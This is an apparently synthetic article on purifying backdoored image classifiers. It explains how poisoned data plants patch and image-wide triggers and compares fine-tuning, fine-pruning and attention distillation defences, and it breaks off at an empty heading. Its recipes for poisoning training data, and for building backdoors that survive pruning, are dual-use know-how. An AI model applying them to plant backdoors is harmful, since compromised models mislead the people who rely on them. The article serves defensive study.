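# Removing backdoors from image classifiers by changing their parameters: patch triggers and image-wide triggers

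## Image backdoors, their triggers and what removal means

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. The classifier labels ordinary images about as accurately as a model without a backdoor, but it outputs the attacker's chosen label when an image contains a particular change, called the trigger. A patch trigger occupies a small area, such as a few pixels in one corner. An image-wide trigger alters most or all of the picture, such as with a faint overlay, a wave of brightness or a slight warp.

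Purification means repairing a backdoored model after training. The defender changes the model's parameters (the learned numbers, often millions of them, that turn an image into a label) so that the trigger no longer works, while trying to preserve its accuracy on ordinary images. Fine-tuning trains the model further on trusted images. Pruning switches off suspect neurons, distillation trains the model to imitate another network, and unlearning trains it to ignore a reconstructed trigger. Some researchers find image-wide triggers harder to remove, some find patches harder, and others hold that a good enough method removes either.

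### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Training adjusts a classifier's parameters until its answers match the labels on a large set of example images. The model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, including one that an attacker has added. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the method that most later attacks follow. The attacker picks some training images at random, stamps the trigger on copies of them, labels every copy as the target class, and adds the copies to the training set. Training then runs as usual. A frog, a truck and a cat that are all labeled "airplane" have only the trigger in common, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. The poisoning rate is the share of training images that carry the trigger.

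A backdoor trigger can be very small. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered digits. They also built a traffic-sign detector that classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the signs bore a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. A buyer who tests either model on clean images has no reason to reject it. However, the digit network had first-layer filters that responded to the trigger, and the traffic-sign network had groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present.

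The attacker in *BadNets* runs the whole training process. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker, who can add a few images to the training data but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. Including 57 pictures of faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses in a training set of around 600,000 made the face recogniser name the target person on more than 90% of the triggered test images.

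Models tend to learn the trigger early. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences, tracked training error separately on poisoned and clean images and found that it usually fell faster on the poisoned ones. One exception was the BadNets patch, which the model learned more slowly than the clean images but just as thoroughly in the end. Wu, Chen and colleagues suspect that such a small patch is not very robust to the random alterations normally made to images during training.

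All the attacks described so far are dirty-label attacks, in which the poisoned images carry wrong labels that can expose the attack to anyone who inspects them. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted examples, and ranked all the images by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 images with the worst-fitting labels included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled.

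A clean-label attack avoids this by poisoning only images that already belong to the target class and leaving their labels unchanged. But the model can then learn to predict the label from the image content, so it has little need for the trigger. When Turner and colleagues restricted the BadNets recipe to correctly labelled images, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one target class, even at 25% poisoning. Clean-label attacks therefore either make the poisoned images hard to recognise, so that the trigger is easier to learn, or poison a great many images. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) used the second approach, and its attack on handwritten digits weakened quickly when less than 20% of the target class was poisoned.

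This matters when comparing attacks at the same poisoning rate. CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most purification results, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, so a 5% rate poisons 2,500 images. A dirty-label attack can take these from anywhere in the dataset, but a clean-label attack takes them all from the target class, which is half of its 5,000 images. At 10%, a clean-label attack poisons every image in the target class.

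### What the defender has to work with

Purification takes place after training. In the usual setting, which Wu and Wang (2021) describe in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, someone has downloaded a model from a source they do not trust and has no access to its training data, but does have a small number of clean, correctly labelled images. This clean tuning set is often about 5% of the training set's size, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Wu and Wang mainly used 500 images.

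In purification, the defender has only the finished model and the clean images. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class, and may not know whether the model has a backdoor. Other defences require more access. Some filter the training data before the model learns from it, and others screen each incoming image while the model is in use.

A defender can set aside some of the clean images to measure how much ordinary accuracy a repair has lost, but cannot measure whether the repair worked, because that would require the trigger. The success figures in the research literature come from experimenters who planted the backdoor themselves. Many defences also have settings, such as a learning rate or a pruning threshold, which a real defender has to choose without knowing how well they remove the backdoor. Wu and Wang suggest planting a known backdoor, such as BadNets, and tuning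 the defence against that. Their own method still worked well when tuned this way, but the approach assumes that one attack's best settings carry over to another's.

### Three triggers as formulas

An image is an array of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. In this section, x is the clean image, t is a pattern of the same dimensions, and x′ is the triggered image.

The BadNets patch needs a mask m, an array with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else:

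$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The pattern completely replaces the image inside the patch and leaves the rest unchanged. Purification experiments usually use a small black-and-white checkerboard in the lower right corner.

The Blended attack, which Chen and colleagues introduced, mixes the pattern into the entire picture:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,t$$

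The blend ratio α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The standard test uses a cartoon of Hello Kitty at α = 0.2, so each pixel becomes 80% of its original value plus 20% of the cartoon's. Chen and colleagues also tried random noise, and remarked that people notice it less than a cartoon at the same ratio.

The two formulas belong to one family. Chen and colleagues wrote down a combined version, equivalent to

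$$x' = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot t,$$

which gives the patch when α = 1 and the full-image blend when m is 1 everywhere. The mask decides where the trigger goes and α decides how strong it is there, and an attacker can set them independently. A faint patch is possible, and so is a strong overlay.

SIG, the attack of Barni and colleagues, adds a sine wave. For the pixel in row i and column j of an image w columns wide,

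$$x'_{i,j} = x_{i,j} + \Delta\,\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{w}\right),$$

with the same amount added to each colour channel and the result cut off at the ends of the permitted range. The value depends only on the column, so the effect is a set of soft vertical stripes. The frequency f is the number of complete waves across the picture and Δ is their amplitude. Barni and colleagues trained their traffic-sign model with Δ = 20 and f = 6, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Benchmarks commonly keep the frequency and double the amplitude to 40. On an image 32 pixels wide that makes six waves, each a little over five pixels long. SIG is a clean-label attack.

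### Four further triggers

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a warp of the whole image as the trigger, with no added pattern. The attacker draws a coarse grid of random displacements, typically 4 by 4, interpolates it smoothly to the full size of the image and shifts every pixel accordingly. The attacker controls training and also trains the model on correctly labelled images with other random warps, so that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor.

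Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) introduced the LF (low-frequency) trigger in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. They noticed that existing triggers, both patches and overlays, add abrupt pixel-to-pixel variation that natural photographs mostly lack. They used this difference to build a detector that caught 98.5% of triggered images. They then used optimisation to search for a smooth trigger without this variation.

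SSBA, the attack in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), gives each image its own faint image-wide trigger, so a defender has no single pattern to reconstruct.

LC, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, alters correctly labelled training images of the target class. It first distorts them so that a classifier has trouble recognising their content, then stamps a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner or all four. The distortion covers the whole image, but only the training images have it. The corner pattern alone sets off the finished backdoor, so LC counts as a patch trigger.

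### A faint change can be a large one

A faint overlay can change an image more than a conspicuous patch does, as measured by Euclidean size. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels and, with three colour channels, 3,072 values, each from 0 to 1 in this example. The Euclidean size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all these values.

A 3×3 patch covers 9 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and changes 27 values, three per pixel. If each value changes by 0.5, the size of the change is √(27 × 0.5²), or about 2.6.

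A blend at α = 0.2 moves every pixel value by 0.2 times the gap between the pattern and the image. If the root mean square of this gap (an average that gives large differences more weight) is 0.4, a typical value moves by 0.08, and the size of the whole change is 0.08 × √3,072, about 4.4.

The 0.5 and the 0.4 are illustrative assumptions. The order could reverse with other images and patterns. For example, a patch that turned pure black into pure white at all 27 values would reach 5.2. The calculation for SIG depends on the image only where values are cut off at the ends of the range. An amplitude of 40 out of 255 is 0.157, and the root mean square of a sine wave is its amplitude divided by √2, so the total comes to about 6.1, which is more than any 3×3 patch can reach.

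The ranking reverses when the change is measured per value, because under the same assumptions the patch moves each value it touches about six times as far as the blend does. Experiments are needed to determine which measure matters more for how firmly a backdoor is embedded in a network.

### Extent, visibility, strength and sample-specificity

A trigger's extent is the part of the image it covers. Discussions of patch and image-wide triggers often conflate extent with other properties, partly because the standard attacks combine them. The following classification is from Wu and colleagues. The only attack in it not yet described is Input-aware, which uses a generator network to produce a different visible pattern for each image.

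| Attack | Extent | Visibility | Same trigger on every image? | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | visible | yes | changed |
| LC | patch | visible | yes | unchanged |
| Input-aware | patch | visible | no | changed |
| Blended | image-wide | invisible | yes | changed |
| SIG | image-wide | invisible | yes | unchanged |
| LF | image-wide | invisible | yes | changed |
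| SSBA | image-wide | invisible | no | changed |
| WaNet | image-wide | invisible | no | changed |

Every patch trigger here is labelled visible and every image-wide trigger invisible. Across all 20 attacks in the benchmark, the only exception is an image-wide attack labelled visible. So an experiment that finds a difference between the benchmark's patches and its image-wide triggers cannot show whether the cause is how much of the image the trigger covers or whether it is visible.

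The label "invisible" is open to doubt for some attacks. Nguyen and Tran made 25 triggered traffic-sign images for each of several attacks, mixed them with the 25 originals, and asked 40 people to pick out the genuine ones. The participants had first learned how each attack works, so the test was stricter than casual inspection. They mistook triggered images for genuine ones 8.7% of the time with patches, 1.4% with Blended, 2.7% with SIG and 38.6% with WaNet. Blended and SIG, both called "invisible", were easier to spot than the patch. Only WaNet came near the 50% expected from guessing.

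A trigger's strength varies separately from both, and the attacker can change it between training and use. Chen and colleagues recommend a low blend ratio for the poisoned training images, which somebody might inspect, and a higher one when the attacker uses the backdoor. Barni and colleagues did the same with a brightness ramp on handwritten digits. With 30% of the images of the digit 4 poisoned at amplitude 30, the attack succeeded on 67% of test images at that amplitude and on 90% at amplitude 80. Patches can also vary in strength. Turner and colleagues made versions of their corner pattern that shift the underlying pixels by as little as 16 out of 255, whereas the original replaces them.

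A trigger is sample-specific if it differs from image to image. A patch can be sample-specific, as in Input-aware, and an image-wide trigger can be the same for every image, as in Blended and SIG. WaNet is a borderline case. It applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting pixel changes depend on the image's content, and the benchmark lists it as sample-specific. Such categories depend a little on who applies them. The first *BackdoorBench* paper (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gave LF as an example of a trigger that can't be described as a simple addition to the image, but two years later their table listed it as additive.

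### Measuring removal

Three figures describe a model before and after purification. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered images that it assigns to the target class, counting only images that do not belong there anyway. In the notation of Turner and colleagues, with f for the model, T for the operation that applies the trigger, y for the true class and y_target for the attacker's class,

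$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[\,f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}}\,\right].$$

Robust accuracy is the share of the same triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. An image cannot count towards both ASR and robust accuracy, so the two add up to at most 100%. They usually add up to less, because the model can choose a class that is neither the attacker's target nor the true class.

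An invented example shows why all three are needed. A ten-class model has a backdoor whose target class is "airplane", and four defences produce the following results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model, before any defence | 93% | 99% | 1% |
| After defence A | 92% | 2% | 88% |
| After defence B | 92% | 2% | 40% |
| After defence C | 92% | 58% | 40% |
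| After defence D | 10% | 0% | 11% |

Defence D has the best ASR but is useless because the model now answers "truck" to every image, as its clean accuracy shows. Defences A and B have the same clean accuracy and ASR, but after B the trigger still causes wrong answers in more than half of cases, without steering them to "airplane". Only robust accuracy shows this difference. Defences B and C have the same clean accuracy and robust accuracy, but after C the attacker still gets the intended answer 58% of the time. Some benchmarks combine the drop in ASR and the loss of clean accuracy into a single score, which can hide such differences.

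The rule leaves out images of the target class because counting them would inflate the ASR. If the target were "airplane" and a tenth of the triggered images showed airplanes, a perfect ten-class model with no backdoor would label those images correctly and have an ASR of 10%. Even with the exclusion, the ASR of a model with no backdoor is not exactly zero. If the model misclassifies 7% of images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.8% of images to the target by accident. A repaired model with an ASR of 1% may therefore be no worse than one that never had a backdoor. In the 2026 re-runs of purification methods, a model counts as cleared if its ASR is 5% or lower.

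How far robust accuracy recovers depends on the dataset as well as the defence. Wu and colleagues compared the shortfall, the amount by which ASR and robust accuracy together fall below 100%, across many pairs of attack and defence. The shortfall grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to a set of German traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). When there are more classes, a model that no longer responds to the trigger but still cannot recognise the image has more possible wrong answers.

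## Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation on clean images

The simplest repairs assume nothing about the trigger's size, position or appearance. The defender has only the clean tuning set, and can affect the trigger only by training further on it or by removing parts of the network that those images do not activate. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) all work this way and are still the usual baselines. *TimeGuard* (2026) includes all three in its comparisons, even though it is about forecasting models, not images.

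### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is ordinary training that starts from the victim model's parameters. The defender runs a batch of clean images through the model and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For each parameter, the gradient of the loss gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. The defender then moves every parameter a small step in the opposite direction. One pass through all the tuning images is an epoch.

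The *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings that many later experiments reuse: 5% of the training data, batches of 256 images and 100 epochs. On CIFAR-10 this comes to ten steps per epoch and a thousand in all, compared with about 39,000 to train the victim model.

A defender wants the model to have a low loss on clean images and a high loss on triggered images labelled with the target class. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, write this goal as minimising the clean loss minus the backdoor loss. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't compute the backdoor loss, so fine-tuning minimises only the clean loss, and any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

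*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor when the loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Training on clean data then leads to the same parameters wherever it starts. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and the attacker chooses where fine-tuning starts. An attacker who can find a low point of the clean loss where the model still has the backdoor can hand over a model close to it, and fine-tuning may then leave the backdoor in place.

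### Why clean images may leave the backdoor in place

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. The last layer produces one score, or logit, $z_k$ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities $p_k$ that add up to 1. If y is the true class, the loss and its gradient at the logits are

$$L=-\log p_y,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y],$$

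where the last symbol is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is therefore the predicted probabilities minus the label. For the logit of the true class, two levels of confidence give

$$p_y=0.99:\quad 0.99-1=-0.01$$
$$p_y=0.80:\quad 0.80-1=-0.20$$

The gradient at the logit is twenty times as large for the second image as for the first. Every gradient further back in the network is this gradient multiplied by other quantities, so fine-tuning hardly changes a victim that already fits the tuning images. This is common because experimenters often take the tuning images from the victim's own training set. A higher learning rate can partly compensate by making every step larger.

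One of the other quantities is the activation, the output of the neuron at the start of the connection. For a weight $w_{jk}$ from neuron j to the logit of class k,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}}=a_j\,\bigl(p_k-\mathbb{1}[k=y]\bigr),$$

where $a_j$ is the activation. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, its outgoing weights get no gradient at all. Its incoming weights get none either in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative values by zero, because a small change to a negative input still gives zero. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, gave this as the reason why fine-tuning fails on some backdoors. If the neurons that detect the trigger are silent on clean images, clean accuracy does not depend on them and fine-tuning leaves them as they were.

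Most training recipes use weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, including the weights of silent neurons. But with a decay of 0.0005, a learning rate of 0.01 and the usual momentum of 0.9, it shrinks a weight by at most about 5% in a thousand steps.

Few neurons are perfectly silent, so it helps to have a version of the argument that covers the whole network. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, treat the network as approximately linear in its parameters. In that approximation, and with squared error as the loss, one small step on clean images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ changes the output on a triggered image $x'$ by an amount proportional to

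$$\sum_i \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta f(x'),\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\bigr\rangle\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr).$$

The first factor is the overlap between the parameters that matter for the triggered image and those that matter for the clean image. The second is the error on the clean image, as before. If the gradients for the two images are at right angles, the overlap is zero, and training on the clean image can continue indefinitely without affecting the backdoor.

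Overlap makes a change possible, but that change could strengthen the backdoor. Under a similar approximation, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for complete removal in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. The tuning task must push the parameters in exactly the opposite direction from backdoor training, while staying at right angles to the ordinary task. Ordinary clean images are not guaranteed to meet either requirement.

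Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four backdoored classifiers on all available clean images, so that a shortage of data could not explain a surviving backdoor. They then measured the clean and backdoor losses along the straight line from the original parameters (t = 0) through the fine-tuned ones (t = 1) to a point twice as far away (t = 2). Up to t = 1 the clean loss fell, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except BadNets (WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA). Beyond t = 1 the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR dropped, with little harm to clean performance.

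Their explanation assumes that the victim starts at a minimum of the backdoor loss. Near a minimum the slope is zero and only the curvature counts, so

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t)-L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0)\approx\frac{t^2}{2}\,d^{\top}Hd,$$

where d is the step from the original to the fine-tuned parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Going twice as far raises the backdoor loss about four times as much. Fine-tuning was moving in a useful direction in these four models and stopped too soon, which is a more hopeful diagnosis than silent neurons. If the relevant weights had received no gradient at all, going further along the same line would not have changed them.

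### Fine-pruning

If some neurons are idle on clean images and may contain the backdoor, the defender can remove them. Fine-pruning does this before fine-tuning. In a convolutional network the unit of removal is a channel, the output of one filter applied across the whole image. The procedure of Liu and colleagues has these steps:

1. Run the clean images through the victim and record the average activation of every channel in the last convolutional layer.
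2. Sort the channels from the quietest to the most active.
3. Remove the quietest channel, measure clean accuracy, and repeat until accuracy has fallen to a set limit.
4. Fine-tune what is left on the clean images.

They chose the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect. How much accuracy to give up is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues stopped once accuracy had dropped by more than 4%, and Wu and colleagues allow a relative drop of 10%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses the largest pruning ratio, between 10% and 95%, that reduces the model's ordinary performance by no more than 2.5%.

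Liu and colleagues found that pruning has roughly three phases. It first removes channels that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which affects neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removes channels that only the trigger activates, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes channels needed to classify clean inputs, and clean accuracy falls. A defender who can measure only clean accuracy can therefore detect only the start of the third phase.

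The 2018 experiments covered three tasks. The face recogniser, for 1,283 people, had the sunglasses trigger of Chen and colleagues, and the traffic-sign detector had the Post-it note trigger of Gu and colleagues. The third model recognised spoken digits, and an added noise pattern made it label each digit as the next one. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on signs. In each case the rate dropped suddenly, after pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the layer's channels.

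Liu and colleagues then considered an attacker who expects pruning. This attacker trains a clean network, prunes its inactive channels, and trains the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to share channels with the ordinary task. The attacker then restores the pruned channels, lowering their biases (the constants added to their inputs) to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes the least active channels removes these decoys first.

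Pruning alone was of little use against this attack. On faces, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. On speech, lowering the attack success rate to 13% now reduced accuracy by 55%. The table gives the results for fine-tuning alone and for the full fine-pruning procedure.

| Task and trigger | Attacker | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning |
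|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, sunglasses | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, sunglasses | expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits, noise | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits, noise | expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, Post-it | expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The traffic-sign attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, so its rows show the share of ordinary accuracy that the trigger destroys. This share is harder to reduce than the success rate for a single target. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any row.

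The sign results fit the argument about silent neurons fairly well. Once the attacker had moved the backdoor into channels that clean images also activate, fine-tuning alone left an attack success rate of 42% instead of 92%. The speech results do not fit the argument, because fine-tuning did slightly worse against the attacker who expected pruning, although the backdoor now shared its channels with ordinary speech. Adding pruning before fine-tuning also lowered the success rate there from 52% to 0%, which removing mere decoys should not have done. On faces, fine-tuning worked even against the ordinary attack, whose backdoor channels were clearly idle on clean images. *Gradient Norm-based Fine-Tuning for Backdoor Defense in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes a newer case like the 2018 speech attack, in which plain fine-tuning kept accuracy high but did not lower the attack success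 rate.

A backdoor does not have to use idle channels. Liu and colleagues point out that a trigger could work by suppressing channels that clean images activate, or by activating a shared channel much more strongly than any clean image does. *UNIT* (2024) provides some evidence for the second possibility. It compares activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images and shows that backdoor neurons respond far more strongly to the triggered ones, for SIG and WaNet as well as for BadNets. Ranking neurons by average clean activation finds such a neuron only if its activation on clean images is also low.

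Pruning can also lower clean accuracy when a model has no working backdoor. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) found that fine-pruning such models reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data, and by 0.3 points with all of it.

### Neural Attention Distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In *Neural Attention Distillation*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) make both from the same backdoored network. The defender fine-tunes a copy of it on the clean images for about ten epochs, then freezes that copy as the teacher. The original network becomes the student and trains on the same images, with an extra penalty whenever its internal activity differs from the teacher's.

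The penalty compares attention maps. At a given layer the network produces C channels, each a grid of H by W activations. Li and colleagues square the activations and add them up over the channels, which leaves a single grid that shows where in the image the network responds most:

$$A(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^2.$$

They divide each map by its overall size, so that only its shape matters, and take the distance between the teacher's map and the student's:

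$$L_{\text{NAD}}(F_T,F_S)=\left\lVert\frac{A(F_T)}{\lVert A(F_T)\rVert_2}-\frac{A(F_S)}{\lVert A(F_S)\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2 .$$

The student minimises the cross-entropy loss plus this distance, added up over several layers (three in their network) and multiplied by a weight β:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{CE}}+\beta\sum_{l}L_{\text{NAD}}\bigl(F_T^{\,l},F_S^{\,l}\bigr).$$

The attention term overcomes one of the two obstacles. Cross-entropy provides almost no gradient when the student correctly classifies a clean image with 99% confidence, but the attention term still provides one as long as the student's attention map differs from the teacher's.

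Li and colleagues also suggest that the maps pass gradient to backdoor neurons that clean images do not activate, because each map adds up all the channels. But under their formula, a neuron whose activation is exactly zero gets no gradient from the maps, because the derivative of $|F_i|^2$ is $2F_i$. Weakly active channels do get some gradient, in proportion to their activation, so the suggestion may hold for backdoor neurons that clean images activate slightly.

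When Li and colleagues matched the raw activations channel by channel, the ASR of BadNets stayed at 98.4%, compared with 3.8% when they matched attention maps, which sum over channels. The result also depends on the teacher. With the untouched victim as teacher and the fine-tuned copy as student, the ASR hardly fell. A teacher trained from scratch on the tuning set had only 61% clean accuracy, but using it reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to under 5%. It also lowered the student's accuracy by 11 points.

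The standard teacher is only partly repaired, so a student that trains for too long starts to copy the remaining backdoor. Li and colleagues therefore recommend stopping after about five epochs. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that NAD still left a noticeable attack success rate, and proposed also matching the relations between attention maps from different layers.

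Li and colleagues set the weight β separately for each attack. They suggest that a defender who does not know the attack raise β until clean accuracy falls to the lowest acceptable level. At β = 50,000, the student lost more than half of its accuracy. Wu and colleagues use the same values for every attack: 500 for the first of the three layers and 1,000 for the other two.

### What the mechanisms predict for patches and image-wide triggers

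Fine-tuning, pruning and distillation don't explicitly use the trigger's shape. Any difference in how well they remove patch and image-wide backdoors must therefore come from how much the channels used by the backdoor overlap with those used by clean images.

A small checkerboard resembles little else in a photograph, so a network could plausibly learn channels that respond only to it. An overlay or a set of stripes mixes with the image content at every position, and the channels that respond to it are more likely to be used for ordinary images too. If so, fine-tuning should have more trouble removing patch triggers, because their channels get little gradient from clean images, and fine-pruning should have more trouble removing image-wide triggers, because their channels are active on clean images.

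The prediction for NAD is less clear. The student and the teacher see only clean images during the repair, so the bright spot that a patch produces in one corner of the attention map never enters the loss. That spot is therefore not a reason to expect NAD to work better on patches.

Zhang and colleagues predict that pruning and NAD work best when the backdoor gradient is closest to a right angle with the clean one, because the two behaviours are then easier to separate. They measured angles of 79° for BadNets, 73° for Blended and 72° for SIG, so by this measure too, the patch trigger should be slightly easier to remove than the two image-wide triggers.

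They tested these attacks on CIFAR-10, as did Li and colleagues. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence. Before the defences, the ASR was at least 99.7% in every case.

| Trigger | Fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Fine-pruning (Li and colleagues) | NAD (Li and colleagues) | Fine-pruning (Zhang and colleagues) | NAD (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 17.2% | 99.7% | 4.8% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
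| Blended (image-wide) | 36.6% | 93.6% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| SIG (image-wide) | 9.2% | 74.3% | 2.5% | 79.1% | 96.5% |

The fine-pruning results of Zhang and colleagues follow the predicted order, but those of Li and colleagues follow the reverse order. The angles also do not explain why SIG survived both methods in the tests of Zhang and colleagues while Blended was nearly eliminated, since the two have almost the same angle. Fine-tuning gives no clear order because the patch falls between the two image-wide triggers.

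Differences between the networks probably explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues used a very narrow network, with only 64 channels in its last group of layers. They suspect that clean and backdoor behaviour had to share those channels, which would make pruning fail for any trigger. Their backdoored networks were also only about 85% accurate, against 93% for those of Zhang and colleagues. Clean images produce larger gradients in a network that fits its data less well, which would help fine-tuning and NAD.

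Li and colleagues offer another explanation for why fine-tuning works against BadNets. During fine-tuning, they randomly shifted images, filled the gaps with black, and blanked out random squares (Cutout). The resulting black edges may resemble the checkerboard trigger, so the model trains on something like the trigger with correct labels. They fine-tuned with one alteration at a time to test this, and concluded that an alteration helps only when it resembles the trigger.

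Their results give this limited support. Cutout reduced BadNets to 28%, but it reduced Blended, whose trigger is a field of random noise, to 15%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, is the alteration most like a blended trigger, but it left that attack at 99%.

The most informative comparison by Li and colleagues keeps the trigger a patch and changes only its position and brightness. After fine-tuning, the ASR was 17% with a checkerboard in the corner, 91% with the same checkerboard in the centre, and 8% with a centre patch at a fifth of the brightness. Li and colleagues conjecture that clean images overwrite the centre less easily, but this would not explain why the darker patches there were easy to remove. NAD reduced the ASR to below 6% for every version. How much of the image a trigger covers therefore cannot alone predict whether fine-tuning will remove the backdoor. The choice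 of trigger cannot predict it either, since in the 2026 re-runs by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning removed BadNets from all 11 models in one set-up and from only one of eight in another.

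## The view that image-wide triggers are harder to remove

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD often remove a BadNets patch but leave a faint overlay working. This contrast is the main evidence that image-wide triggers are harder to remove. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that fine-tuning cannot resist strong attacks such as Blended and LF. They tested PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network common in this research, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning and a 5% clean tuning set. The table gives the ASR before and after four defences. Neural Cleanse, in the last column, reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

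| Attack | Extent | Before | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 93.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware | patch | 98.4% | 65.9% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 99.0% |
| Blended | image-wide | 97.7% | 82.2% | 8.3% | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| LF | image-wide | 99.1% | 93.9% | 21.3% | 75.5% | 99.1% |
| SSBA | image-wide | 97.1% | 90.0% | 20.3% | 70.8% | 97.1% |
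| SIG | image-wide | 97.9% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 97.9% |
| WaNet | image-wide | 98.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.9% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated BadNets but left Blended, LF and SSBA above 80%. Using more clean data helped only a little, as a tuning set of 10% still left Blended at 77%, LF at 69% and SSBA at 65%.

The split between patches and image-wide triggers is not perfect. Input-aware is a patch, but it survived fine-tuning at 66%. SIG and WaNet cover the whole image, but fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD nearly removed SIG and fully removed WaNet. Zhu and colleagues call Blended, LF and SSBA "complex" attacks but do not say that their extent makes them hard to remove.

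In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put patches and blended patterns in separate classes of trigger. They conclude that many older tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with sample-specific triggers. This only partly supports the view that image-wide triggers are harder to remove, because the Input-aware attack uses a sample-specific patch, and the Blended attack uses an image-wide trigger that is not sample-specific.

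### The 2026 re-runs

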